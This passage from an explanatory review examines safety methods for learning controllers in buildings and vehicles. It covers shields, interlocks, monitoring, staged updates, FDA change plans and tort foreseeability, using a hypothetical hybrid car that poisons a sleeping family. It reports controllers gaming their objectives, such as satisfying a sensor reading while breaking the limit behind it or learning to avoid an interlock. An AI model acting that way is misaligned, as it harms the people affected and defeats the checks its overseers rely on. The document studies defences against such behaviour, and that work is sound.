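| Ruddick and colleagues | Four real copies of a house's electrical system | Power through the grid connection, the battery and the car charger | No |
| Mulayim and colleagues | One occupied house | Planned heating power, with temperature as a penalty | No |
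| *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Simulation with eight zones | Air temperature from 20 to 26°C | No |
| Huo and colleagues | Simulated houses | Room temperature | No |
| Polymenakos and colleagues | Simulation of two rooms | Temperature in one room | No |

*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on shields because its controller learned on real equipment. The team built four copies of a home's electrical system in Belgium, each with solar panels, a battery, an emulated car charger and heaters that imitated a family's consumption. Four controllers rotated among these systems for 48 days. One used reinforcement learning, one followed simple rules, one used a decision tree developed in simulation, and one used *model predictive control*, which plans ahead with a model, carries out the first step and then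 plans again.

Each controller chose settings for the battery and the charger every 15 minutes. A safety layer (a shield, in the sense used here) checked those settings every five seconds and replaced unsafe ones with the closest settings that satisfied its constraints. If the controller's settings were too far from any safe ones, the layer switched to a simple fallback policy.

| Controller | Electricity cost over the trial | Energy drawn or exported above the grid limit |
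|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | €216.1 | 593.9 Wh |
| Simple rules | €171.7 | 408.4 Wh |
| Model predictive control | €172.8 | 295.5 Wh |
| Decision tree | €171.7 | 27.1 Wh |

The violations were small. Over 48 days, the worst total equalled the energy a two-kilowatt heater uses in about 18 minutes. The learning controller was still in training, which explains its high cost. But the layer was supposed to prevent every violation, and it failed partly because the batteries, when nearly empty, delivered less power than the model predicted. One battery, if it stopped discharging below 10 per cent, would not start again until it was recharged above that level. Ruddick and colleagues found no mention of this in the manufacturer's documents. The layer's software also crashed occasionally, for reasons they couldn't determine. They put its uptime at 99.97 per cent, which means about five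 missed checks a day in each house.

The most serious failure came from the constraint. It limited *active power*, the part of the electrical flow that does useful work. The heaters and their dimmers also drew *reactive power*, which flows back and forth without doing work but adds to the load on the wires. A house could therefore satisfy the constraint and still overload its connection, and a main circuit breaker tripped. Halfway through the trial, the researchers rewrote the constraint to limit the combination of active and reactive power. The original limit of 9.2 kilowatts was about half a kilowatt too high.

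They conclude that the layer allows safe learning on real equipment if the constraints are accurate, but that writing accurate constraints is "error-prone". The layer was useful for all four controllers, and the simple rules triggered it most often.

#### An occupied house

Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested two controllers in an occupied, all-electric house in Indiana (*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*). Each ran the heat pump for about a month, in different winters. By their count, earlier peer-reviewed field tests of reinforcement learning in homes totaled only 43 days.

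After adjustment for the weather, reinforcement learning used 20.9 per cent less heating energy than a constant thermostat setting (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 38.3), and predictive control used 18.1 per cent less (4.4 to 30.9). Much of the saving came from keeping the house colder. The occupants preferred 19.5°C on average, but the learning controller kept the house at an average of 18.3°C. After adjustment for indoor temperature as well, the savings fell to 8.0 per cent for reinforcement learning and 11.3 per cent for predictive control. The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learning controller, first on its second day.

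The controllers had hard limits only on the heating power they could plan. Temperature violations were penalized but not forbidden, and the learning controller accepted some to save energy. The power limits did not directly constrain the heat pump, because the thermostat accepted only a target temperature. The heat pump sometimes used very different amounts of power from those the controller had planned.

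The learning controller also kept updating its model of the house, and by the end of the month the model implied that sunshine cooled the rooms. The controller still saved energy, which is reassuring about its usefulness. But its good performance didn't reveal the error, which is worrying for anyone who wants to build a barrier on a learned model.

#### A certificate for a heating controller

The August 2026 paper *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* claims to prove that a trained neural network will keep all eight zones of a simulated Moroccan test site between 20 and 26°C.

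The proof starts from recorded states of the simulation and the temperatures that followed ten minutes later. Any new state should lie close to a recorded one. If temperatures respond only so strongly to small differences in the state, the weather or the controller's commands, the next temperature can differ from the recorded one by no more than a buffer *r*. So if every recorded temperature stays at least *r* inside the band, every new one must stay inside the band. The paper adds up the separate contributions to the buffer:

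r = 0.372 + 0.277 + 0.332 + 0.016 = 0.997°C

This is less than 3°C, half the width of the band, and the paper reports the difference as a safety margin of 2.003°C.

The paper's own theorem, however, requires the recorded temperatures to stay between about 21 and 25°C, and the paper reports only that they stayed between 20 and 26°C. It also estimates the building's maximum sensitivities from the largest ones in its simulation data, which can be lower than the true maximums. It measures coverage by the distance between neighbouring records, which shows how densely the data fill the conditions that occurred but gives no information about conditions that didn't.

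The headline results also came from different policies than the one that was certified. One controller used 27.6 per cent less energy than simple rules, but at least one zone was outside the comfort band 37.8 per cent of the time. A second controller cut the time outside the band from 46.6 to 15.4 per cent and used 2.4 per cent less energy. For certification, the researchers retrained the second controller with 99 per cent of the reward's weight on comfort, and they do not give an energy saving for the retrained version.

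#### Two simpler simulations

Huo and colleagues use their own shield to keep room temperatures within limits. For each level of cooling, it calculates the temperature at which the room would eventually settle, and it permits only levels for which that temperature is within the comfort range. It doesn't check whether the room stays within the range before then. The shield's thermal model also has the same parameters as the simulated house, so tests in that simulation can't show how well the shield works when its model is wrong.

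Polymenakos and colleagues tested their method on two simulated rooms with a shared air supply. The controller had to warm one room from 15 to 20°C without letting the other exceed 20.5°C. Without a constraint, it broke the limit in an average of 4.5 of 5 twelve-hour trials. With their method, it never broke the limit and tracked the target temperatures almost as well. A fixed penalty also prevented violations, but the average temperature error rose by about a third.

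### Hazards that nobody named

A constraint protects only what someone has specified and the system can sense. Each of these buildings could stay within its temperature or power limits while carbon monoxide filled the bedrooms. Specifying something close to the danger may not be enough either. In the case of the tripped breaker, the engineers knew they had to protect the connection but chose the wrong quantity to limit. One controller described earlier has an override for indoor air, but it responds to carbon dioxide, not carbon monoxide.

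Constraints are still useful despite this objection, since a rule against running the engine indoors would have saved Calo's household. Researchers have also proposed several ways to protect against hazards without listing them all.

### Permitting actions only in approved contexts

Designers can instead forbid an action everywhere except in contexts they have approved. A ban on starting the engine in garages doesn't cover barns unless the designers thought to include them. A rule that the engine may start only when someone is driving covers barns, underground car parks and anywhere else a car might be parked, even though it doesn't mention exhaust gas.

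This assumes that the designers can list the dangerous actions, that the car can recognise an approved context, and that the context is safe. It also gives up whatever good the controller could have done elsewhere, which for the invented car is half a litre of petrol a day. The makers might try to recover some of that by also approving engine starts when the car is parked outdoors, but they would then need software to distinguish a driveway from a garage. If three in ten cars spend the night in a closed garage, and the software mistakes one garage in a thousand for a driveway, it would wrongly permit engine starts in 30 cars in a fleet of 100,000 every night. Even a car correctly identified as outdoors could be dangerous to start, for example if its exhaust pipe is buried in snow.

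A gradual version grants permission as experience accumulates. Tian and colleagues, whose method starts from a conventional controller, calculate each command as

action = β × (conventional action) + (1 − β) × (learned action)

where β depends on the situation. It starts close to 1 everywhere and falls where the learned policy has proved itself. The conventional controller plans with an estimated model and has the safety limits built in.

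In the garage, this method has two weaknesses. First, the average of a safe action and an unsafe one isn't always safe. With β at 0.9, a conventional command of "off" and a learned command of "full" would give an engine setting of 0.1, which at one air change an hour would eventually bring the garage to about 68 ppm. The second weakness is more serious. The method adjusts β to increase the expected reward, and Tian and colleagues prove that once the learned policy is optimal, the best value of β is zero, so the conventional controller no longer affects the action. If the reward counts only petrol, the conventional controller's protection will steadily disappear as the system learns. The method suits problems where the reward already includes the harm and the learned controller only needs more training.

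### Penalising large side effects

Another approach penalises a controller for changing the world more than its task requires, whatever the change is. In *relative reachability*, a proposal by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, the penalty is the average over possible states *s* of

max(0, reachability of *s* if the controller had done nothing − reachability of *s* now)

where reachability is close to 1 for a state that the controller can get to quickly and 0 for one that it can never get to. The controller therefore loses reward for cutting off options, and most of all for doing something irreversible. *Attainable utility preservation*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, gives the controller a set of auxiliary goals and penalises actions that change how well it could achieve them:

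penalty = average over goals *i* of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is the total reward the controller could expect to earn under goal *i*. Gaining ability counts as much as losing it, which discourages the controller from acquiring more power over its surroundings than it needs.

This approach is attractive because designers don't have to assign a penalty to each kind of harm. If the car's model of the world included the family, their deaths would make a huge number of states permanently unreachable, so the penalty would be large even though no designer had mentioned poisoning.

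But the model has to include the family. If the car's model represents only its battery, fuel and position, none of its states distinguish living people from dead ones, so poisoning the family adds nothing to the penalty. Adding the garage's air to the model doesn't help much, because the air recovers. One air change an hour brings the gas from 680 ppm to below 10 ppm in a little over four hours. If reachability falls by 1 per cent for every ten minutes needed to reach a state, a clean garage still has a reachability of about 0.78, so the gas incurs only a small penalty.

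The petrol would count for more because the car can't refill its own tank, so the penalty might stop the overnight run, which burns a litre. But the penalty would also apply to driving, which burns more, so the designers would have to weaken it until a normal day's driving was worthwhile. The penalty for burning a litre overnight would then be too small to matter much.

Both proposals also need a definition of doing nothing, which is easy to give for a parked car but harder for the fan that kept exhaust out of the Iowa house. Doing nothing could mean leaving the fan on or switching it off. If the designers chose "off", the penalty would discourage the controller from running the fan to protect the family.

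### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

A controller could instead stop and ask a person whenever it meets an unfamiliar situation. Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell study this approach mathematically in settings where some mistakes can't be undone. Under certain conditions, a learner can become almost as safe as its mentor while asking less and less often. One important condition is that advice about one situation also applies to similar ones.

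Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter propose a pessimistic learner. It keeps a set of plausible models of the world, judges each plan by the model in which it turns out worst, and defers to a mentor when its own prospects look poor. They aim to make it very unlikely that the learner will cause an unprecedented kind of event, without anyone having to list the disasters in advance. But keeping and comparing every plausible model of the world is far beyond a car's computer, so an engineer would have to use a rough approximation, and their proof would no longer apply directly. Precedent can also mislead the learner. If an owner has often started the engine in the garage to drive out, a learner that doesn't distinguish thirty seconds from eight hours could treat running it there overnight as familiar.

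The number of questions can be a serious problem. Suppose the car describes each night by six features, such as temperature and battery charge, and sorts each feature into ten bands. That gives a million kinds of night, and one car asking one question a night would need more than 2,700 years to cover them all. A fleet of 100,000 cars could cover them in as little as ten nights, or 50 if owners answered one message in five, but only by applying one household's answer to another. That answer might not apply to the other household, since the car can't always tell a leaky garage from a safe one.

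The mentor also has to know the answer. Most owners would probably say yes to the message "May I charge the battery tonight?" They would say no to "May I run the petrol engine in your closed garage until morning?", but a designer who thought of that wording would already have found the hazard.

Finally, the controller has to do something while it waits for an answer. The car can leave its engine off, and the family loses half a litre of petrol. But a boiler that shuts down while it waits on a freezing night could endanger an elderly person living alone, and stopping a car park's fan could poison the people below. The designers of those controllers have to work out a safe waiting state before the controller sends its first question.

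## Monitoring, independent shut-offs and control of updates

Constraints protect people only from dangers that somebody specified, so Calo's manufacturer also needs to notice when a car already on sale starts doing something dangerous. The manufacturer could monitor the harmful quantity, the context in which the controller acts, or changes in the controller's policy.

| What the maker monitors | First warning in the garage case | When it comes | What it misses |
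|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide in the bedrooms | 35 ppm | About two and a half hours after the engine starts, in a house with mid-range airflow | Any other kind of harm |
| Carbon monoxide in the garage | 35 ppm | About three minutes after the engine starts | Any other kind of harm |
| Operating context | The engine is running in a parked car with nobody inside | Immediately | Danger in contexts that look normal |
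| Changes in the policy | The battery level that triggers the engine has risen by 10 percentage points | Eight weeks before the first run, for the family at the bottom of the hill | A policy that hasn't changed but meets a new kind of garage |

The policy monitor gives the earliest warning, but only if the behaviour develops through gradual changes in the policy. In Calo's version, the car finds the strategy by experiment, so the first overnight run happens before the policy changes. A policy monitor also has to distinguish dangerous changes from useful ones, and the anomaly detectors that Pan and colleagues tested varied in how well they did this.

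Monitoring the context works in every version of the story, though the reason for monitoring might have nothing to do with the hazard. A designer who had never thought of poisoning could still ask for a report whenever an empty car's engine runs for ten minutes, because that wastes petrol or suggests a thief.

Calo, in Communications of the ACM, sees the permanent connection between companies and their products as problematic in some ways but also as an opportunity for better monitoring. After a report from one car, the maker could block parked engine starts in the other 99,999 by the next evening. This only works if the product is connected. Manufacturers and other experts consulted for the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Safety of Smart Domestic Appliances* (2023), a study by London Economics, said that people who buy smart appliances frequently never connect them. The study also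 warns that switching off a product remotely can do harm, for example if a refrigerator holds medicine. A car in a concrete basement may have no signal at all, so the device that stops the engine has to be in the car.

### Why the interlock must be separate

An interlock is a simple device, independent of the controller, that blocks or stops an action when it senses a dangerous condition. Here it could be a carbon monoxide sensor on the car's body and a relay that cuts the engine whenever nobody is driving. Unlike a shield, which checks the controller's commands against a rule and a model, the interlock measures the gas, so it works whether the engine started because of a learned strategy, a random experiment or a stuck switch.

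Suppose the controller runs the engine dangerously on one night in 1,000, and the interlock fails on one night in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen on one night in 100,000. Now suppose the two share a sensor, which wrongly reads zero on one night in 2,000. On those nights the controller treats the air as clean and runs the engine, and the interlock does nothing. The engine then runs dangerously without being shut off at least fifty times as often as it would if the failures were independent.

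Another reason for separate sensors is that a learning controller can learn to satisfy a faulty sensor while breaking the limit that the sensor is meant to check. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a learning controller on chillers, the machines that cool water for air conditioning in large buildings. One sensor checked that the water stayed at or below 45°F, while another, inside the chiller, read 2°F higher. The controller learned to ask the chiller for 47°F, which brought the checked reading to exactly 45°F. This usefully corrected for a badly calibrated instrument. But if the checking sensor had been the faulty one, the same behavior would have kept the water above its limit while the checked reading stayed at 45°F.

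Sharing software between the controller and the interlock is risky because one crash can stop both, and one update can change both. Sharing power is especially unwise in a hybrid, where a low battery prompts the controller to start the engine. The interlock could have its own small cell and a relay that needs power to permit a parked engine start, so that a dead cell would keep the engine off.

Even with separate hardware, the controller can still learn about the interlock. Each time the relay cuts the engine, the car has burned petrol and gained little charge, so the policy could learn to run the engine mostly on windy nights, as with the penalty sensor beside the garage door. To prevent this, a single relay trip could disable parked engine starts until a technician has looked at the car.

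### How much time there is

The engine has to stop before the house reaches its limit, because the gas already in the garage keeps leaking indoors. In the Iowa house with the leaky wall, EPA's average engine would bring the bedrooms to 35 ppm after about 94 minutes. If the engine stopped then, the level would still climb to about 56 ppm over roughly the next hour and a half. The engine must stop within about 58 minutes to keep the house from ever exceeding 35 ppm.

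The time in hand is

T − t − s − a

where T is the latest safe moment to stop the engine, t is the time the gas takes to reach the sensor's threshold, s is the sensor's delay and a is the time the relay takes to act. The table assumes a sensor in the garage with a threshold of 35 ppm, and it assumes the values of s and a.

| | Average emissions | 20 times the average, as from a very dirty cold start |
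|---|---|---|
| Latest safe stop (T) | 58 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Garage reaches 35 ppm (t) | 3 minutes | 9 seconds |
| Sensor delay (s) | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Relay and engine stop (a) | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Time in hand | About 53 minutes | About 40 seconds |

A sensor with a three-minute delay would be fast enough for the average engine but too slow for the dirty one. Even with the faster sensor, someone working in the garage during the cold start would be breathing about 500 ppm when the engine stopped. A bedroom sensor that triggered only at 35 ppm would be too late in both cases. An ordinary household alarm would be even worse, since one that only just met the American standard could stay silent for nearly six hours in this house with average emissions.

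### False alarms and dead sensors

A threshold of 35 ppm would often trip for harmless reasons, such as a family starting a cold car to drive to work on a winter morning. Greiner and Schwab tested a cold start like this.

Suppose each car in a fleet of 100,000 has a false sensor trip one night in 1,000 and a dangerous engine run one night in a million. The fleet then has 100 false trips every night and one genuine trip every ten nights, so only about one trip in a thousand is genuine. If every trip set off a siren, many owners would disconnect it. An interlock can instead block a parked engine start silently. The family loses half a litre of petrol, probably without noticing, and has no reason to tamper with anything. The siren can have a higher threshold than the interlock.

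Sensors also fail without any sign. If one fails on average every ten years and a mechanic tests it once a year, it will be broken about 5 per cent of the time. Monthly tests would cut that to about 0.4 per cent. The car could also test the sensor itself, since one that shows nothing after a month of cold starts in a garage is probably broken.

Adding sensors helps too, but how they vote matters. With a 5 per cent chance that each is dead, and one false trip in 1,000 nights each:

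| Arrangement | Chance of missing real gas | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5% | 1 in 1,000 nights |
| Two, either can stop the engine | 0.25% | 2 in 1,000 nights |
| Two, both must agree | 9.75% | 1 in a million nights |
| Three, any two must agree | 0.7% | 3 in a million nights |

These figures apply only if the sensors fail independently. Three sensors from one faulty batch, or three under the same layer of road salt, may behave more like a single sensor.

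### Cooling at Google and in two other sites

Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, made the best-documented attempt to put a learned controller behind several safeguards. In 2016 their system only recommended how to cool data centres, and human operators carried out the recommendations. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) announced the result. Two years later, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that the system was operating the equipment directly.

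Every five minutes, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the action with the lowest predicted use that satisfies its safety constraints. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The system discards actions it has low confidence in. It checks the rest against the operators' constraints, and the data centre's local control system checks them again against its own. The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication, and software continuously monitors for violations. If one occurs, control passes automatically to a neutral state without jolting the equipment. Conventional rules serve as a backup, and a human operator can take over at any time.

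The double check resembles an interlock, but Gamble and Gao do not say that it has separate sensors. They also limited the system to a narrower range than it could have used, accepting smaller savings. Efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline at launch and around 30 per cent better nine months later.

Some of the strategies surprised the plant's operators. Dan Fuenffinger, one of them, was amazed that the system learned to exploit winter weather by producing colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Like the overnight engine run, this was an unusual use of equipment that improved the score. It was harmless, and the operators were watching the plant and knew enough about it to judge whether the strategy was safe.

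Luo and colleagues, most of them from DeepMind and Google, then tested a similar algorithm on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. They worked with Trane, which supplies building controls. For three months at each site, the learning controller and Trane's rule-based one ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers discarded data from the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learning controller used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the other site.

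This controller retrained every day, and in 5 per cent of its decisions it chose an uncertain but promising action from those it predicted to be safe. It was subject to 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on what the sensors measured. If it broke one by more than a set tolerance, or found no permitted action, rule-based control took over. Either company could also switch it off, but only a person at Trane could switch it back on.

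Two of the team's difficulties matter to anyone who relies on monitoring. First, sensor readings went missing, jumped, or stuck at one value. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but the team found others only by watching the controller closely or after the plant had removed it from control. Second, the model at first made accurate predictions while ignoring the controller's actions. The older rules had nearly always taken the same actions, so the records contained little evidence of what other actions would do, and the usual measure of error was low. The team found the problem by changing one action at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. A few dozen such tests became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model.

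*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's own system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. The paper by Luo and colleagues comes close to being such a source, since it calls its core reinforcement learning algorithm similar to the one in Google's data centres.

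More recent information comes largely from vendors. Jim Gao, who worked on the Google system, now runs Phaidra. In Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, he said the company uses reinforcement learning to operate customers' industrial plants directly. Phaidra's *News & announcements* records a March 2025 partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, and its *Maximize resilience and token throughput across your AI factory infrastructure* lists a liquid-cooling project in March 2026 and a deployment at Aligned Data Centers that September. These announcements suggest that the technology is spreading, but they aren't safety records. In January 2026, Data Centre Magazine (2026) was still citing the 40 per cent figure from ten years earlier.

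### Checking a change before it takes effect

A maker can first run a new policy in shadow mode, where its commands are only logged while the old policy controls the equipment, as in the hotel trial of Ali and colleagues. If the new policy for Calo's car logged "start engine" at two in the morning in a closed garage, an engineer could see the command before it started any engine.

Shadow mode can miss some hazards, though, because the new policy's commands are never carried out. Suppose the new policy would let the battery run down on the way home and then start the engine overnight to recharge it. The old policy keeps the battery at 60 per cent, so the car arrives home well charged every evening and the shadow policy never logs the engine start. That behaviour would appear only once the new policy controlled the car.

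The next step is therefore to give the new policy control in a few places. If it starts the engine in an empty garaged car on one night in 1,000, releasing it to 100,000 such cars at once would produce about 100 engine runs on the first night. A trial in 100 such cars over 30 nights would produce about three, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. As in the earlier 100-car trial, the maker would have to count engine runs, not just poisonings.

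Comparing the old and new policies on alternate days, as Luo and colleagues did, removes much of the effect of weather and habits. For the car, the maker would have to discard data from the morning after each switch, because the battery's charge would still reflect the previous policy's choices. It would also have to compare behaviour, because the policy that runs the engine overnight would look better on fuel use alone. A list of situations in which the new policy gives a command that the old one never gave would be much more informative than the fuel figures.

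Finally, to be able to undo an update, the maker should keep the old version in the car, decide in advance what will trigger a return to it, and test the return. Rolling back an adaptive controller is harder because each car has its own learned settings. Restoring the old software without the old settings could leave the dangerous behavior in place.

### A working model from medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces this problem with medical software that improves through retraining. Makers must generally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety, which would be slow for a product they retrain every few months. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes an alternative in which the maker asks for approval of future changes along with the device. The plan has three parts:

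- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. It states whether software or people will carry them out, how often, and whether every device will change alike or each will adapt to its own site.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, retraining methods, tests and pass marks, and how updates will reach users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination.

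If a change fails its tests and the maker can't fix the problem, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change. The FDA is open to automatic updates but suggests that makers clearly limit how far the updates can go. It also asks how makers will verify that alarms still work after an update, monitor the device in use, and return to an earlier version if necessary.

The tests compare each new version with both the previous one and the original. If a patient monitor detects 95 per cent of emergencies and each update may lose up to one percentage point against its predecessor, ten updates could each pass and leave it detecting 85 per cent. Applying the same limit against the original would stop this decline at the second update.

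The FDA describes a hypothetical monitor whose maker has approval to retrain it for fewer false alarms. After retraining, the maker notices that the monitor can also predict emergencies. The maker needs a new application to market this ability because the plan did not include it, even though it looks like an improvement. A similar plan for Calo's car could require separate approval for any new use of the engine while parked. Running the engine overnight would then fall outside the plan, even if nobody had mentioned carbon monoxide.

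But somebody still has to notice the new behaviour. If the pass marks covered only fuel, comfort and crashes, the retrained car would meet them all.

FDA has authorised such plans through all three of its main routes to market, according to Healthcare Dive, and it reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review. Under the newer version, changes outside the plan still require a new submission (Ballard Spahr, 2025). The guidance isn't binding, but a maker that departs from an approved plan can be in breach of the law. No regulator approves domestic boiler software in this way, so a boiler maker that adopted the scheme would mostly be checking its own work. European law places some duties on makers of products that keep learning.

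### Whether monitoring comes too late

Some monitoring in use, such as a sensor in the bedroom, finds a hazard only once somebody is exposed to it. This is less true of the other methods, because people can be near a hazard for a while before it harms them. The context monitor responds as soon as the engine starts, when the garage is empty and the air is still clean. With average emissions, the interlock in the leaky house has 53 minutes to spare. Shadow mode exposes nobody, and a small release exposes a hundred households instead of a hundred thousand.

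Household alarms can detect carbon monoxide even though Calo's designers, who never thought of the gas, would never have fitted a sensor for it. Families buy these alarms because of furnaces and blocked flues, but an alarm that measures the gas protects them just as well when it comes from a car, if the level is high enough. In the unverified forum account of the plug-in hybrid, the household's own detectors revealed the gas. A maker can't count on this for every hazard, because few homes contain a general-purpose detector for anything except smoke, heat and a couple of gases.

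Monitoring can also fail when a hazard develops too quickly or too slowly. If a controller let unburned gas collect near a flame, an explosion could come seconds after the first warning. If it ran a ventilation system so low that mould grew inside the walls over three winters, a 30-night release would not reveal the problem. Makers have to find both kinds of hazard by analysis before release or, for the slow ones, keep measuring for years.

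## Foreseeability and liability for harm nobody predicted

If every safeguard fails and Calo's household dies, the relatives may sue the carmaker. In Communications of the ACM, Calo argues that they might lose, even though nobody doubts that the car killed the family. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A company is liable only if it could foresee at least the category of harm that occurred.
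2. The designers could not foresee that their car would poison anyone.
3. So the company is not liable, and the relatives may have nobody else to sue.

Under *strict liability*, an injured person doesn't have to show that the defendant was careless, as they would in an ordinary negligence claim. But according to Calo, courts still ask whether the category of harm was foreseeable. This is part of *proximate cause*, the rule that stops liability from extending to every consequence of an action. In his example, a demolition company using explosives has to pay if underground vibrations bring down a nearby parking garage, however careful it was, but not if the vibrations lead mink on a nearby farm to eat their young.

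Calo doesn't want the relatives to lose. He thinks courts may have to give up foreseeability as a limit on liability, because otherwise society will have "victims without perpetrators". In his 2015 article, he suggested that the law might rely more on managing risk, as it already does for pollution and finance.

### The mink case

Judge Hamley (1954) delivered the Washington Supreme Court's decision in *Foster v. Preston Mill Co*. In May 1951, during the season when mink give birth, a logging company began blasting a road about two and a quarter miles from B. W. Foster's mink ranch. The blasting frightened the mothers, which ran back and forth in their cages and killed their kittens. After 35 or 40 kittens had died, the ranch manager told the company, which reduced its usual charge from 19 or 20 sticks of explosive to 14 but went on blasting.

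Foster claimed only for kittens that died after this warning, and the trial judge awarded him $1,953.68. The Supreme Court reversed the award, although the company already knew what its blasting did to mink when these kittens died, which made the harm foreseeable in the everyday sense.

Hamley instead asked whether this harm came from the risk that makes blasting dangerous enough for strict liability. He found that this risk is flying debris, or vibration that directly damages people and property. The vibration at the ranch was no worse than the ordinary disturbances of life in the area, and he blamed the loss on the "exceedingly nervous disposition of mink".

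Calo's premise still has some support. The rule that Hamley quoted from the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, protects only people and property that the company "should recognize as likely to be harmed", so foresight plays some part in strict liability. But the mink case is a poor example of a company escaping liability because it could not foresee the harm.

A court applying Hamley's question to the carmaker would ask whether poisoning is one of the things that make a petrol engine dangerous. It plainly is, and a family sleeping next to its garage is not unusual. The comparison is imperfect because Hamley was applying the law on dangerous activities, while a claim about a car would normally fall under product liability.

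Hamley's decision also weakens the argument that victims have no remedy when a defendant is not strictly liable. He noted that people hurt by horses that bolted during blasting had won negligence claims, and that other mink farmers had won by showing that someone trespassed or flew unlawfully low over their land.

### Four descriptions of one night

Even if courts do require a foreseeable category of harm, they have to decide what the category is. All of these descriptions fit the garage case:

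| Description | Could a reasonable carmaker have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| A car hurt somebody | Yes |
| Exhaust from an engine in a garage poisoned the people in the house | Yes, since engines have killed people this way for decades |
| A hybrid started its own engine to charge its battery and poisoned the household | Probably, since ordinary hybrids already start their engines to recharge |
| A fuel-saving routine discovered overnight charging a month after the sale and killed a family | Probably not |

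The carmaker's lawyers would choose the last description and the relatives' lawyers the second. British courts have sometimes accepted the broader description of an accident and sometimes the narrower one. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps by an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. It exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even if the explosion was not. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a lid fell into a vat of extremely hot liquid, and an unexpected chemical reaction threw the liquid over a worker. He lost because the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as different from a foreseeable splash.

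The second description seems best because it names the injury and the danger behind it, as Hamley did when he asked what makes blasting hazardous. The first is so broad that it would hardly limit liability. The last includes every step that led the car to cause the harm, and almost any accident looks unprecedented when described in enough detail.

Calo's second premise is also weak because his designers' statement that they never imagined a poisoning "in their wildest nightmares" is evidence only of what they actually foresaw. *Towards Computational Foreseeability* (Kraus, Boggess and colleagues, 2025) explains that a defendant can also be negligent if a reasonable person in the same situation would have foreseen the risk. A routine hazard analysis could have alerted the designers to the danger of exhaust in an enclosed space.

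These objections weaken the example more than the general worry. Calo's 2015 article predicts the most acute difficulties for machines that are both unpredictable and able to act physically on the world. But the category of harm may be easier to foresee for such machines. They can poison, burn, crush or drown people, and engineers know which machines can do which. A new drug might injure people in a way medicine has never seen, but if a controller finds a new use for an engine, a fan or a boiler, any injury it causes will usually be of a familiar kind, even if it happens in an unfamiliar way. A new category of harm seems more likely where many programs interact, as in a financial market.

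### Who was in a position to know

In *The Path of Robotics Law*, a reply to Calo's earlier article, Balkin (2015) accepts that some injury at some point is foreseeable whenever a company introduces a new technology. But how and when it will happen may not be foreseeable to each of the people involved, who might include the owner, the retailer, the hardware designer and several programmers. In the garage example, the firm that wrote the learning software might know nothing about exhaust, and the firm that built the engine might not know that software could start it at night.

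Liability without fault is the traditional solution, but Balkin warns that it may stifle innovation in a young field and may not suit criminal law.

Evelyn McDonald, a reader, argued in a letter (*Teach the Law (and the AI) 'Foreseeability'*, Communications of the ACM) about Calo's essay that it may be impossible to find out afterwards why the software did what it did, especially if the maker claims it is proprietary. Courts in different places could then reach very different judgments on similar facts. She also compared the car to the imaginary AI that is told to make paper clips and, when it runs out of wire, makes them out of anything else it can find.

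Calo agreed that nobody can know how AI will be deployed, but he had doubts about the paper-clip story. It requires a system too limited to do anything but follow one objective, yet clever enough to overcome all human resistance. The garage case doesn't need that combination, because the people are asleep and can't resist the car.

McDonald's point about evidence is separate from foreseeability, because even a generous legal rule would not help relatives who can't show why the engine started. The doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") partly addresses this by letting courts infer negligence from the accident. In the classic case, a barrel rolled out of a warehouse window and hit a passer-by, who didn't have to explain why it fell. But the claimant must show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, and Calo (2015) questions whether anyone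 has such control of a robot with many suppliers. The carmaker could also argue that the family controlled the charging cable.

#### Unpredictability as a design choice

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI first published in the *Journal of Tort Law*, argues that developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over systems that people can interpret and predict, so unpredictability does not simply come with advanced AI. On this view, a developer who made that choice should not escape liability just because the path to an injury was new or obscure.

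The article's remedy depends on the stages of an American negligence claim. A court asks first whether the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, then whether it breached that duty, and finally whether the breach was the proximate cause of the injury. Foreseeability can matter at each stage. Under the article's proposal, clear rules that favour the injured person would replace detailed inquiries into duty, while breach and proximate cause would still depend on the facts of each case. The carmaker would then find it hard to deny that it owed the family a duty. But Calo identifies proximate cause as the obstacle, and the company could still argue at that stage that nobody foresaw a poisoning.

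Rane focuses more on incentives in *The Foreseeability Paradox*. Ordinary people can't predict harmful AI behaviour by instinct, because it often differs from human behaviour in unexpected ways. Developers could predict much more of it, given time and money, but they currently have the least incentive to try.

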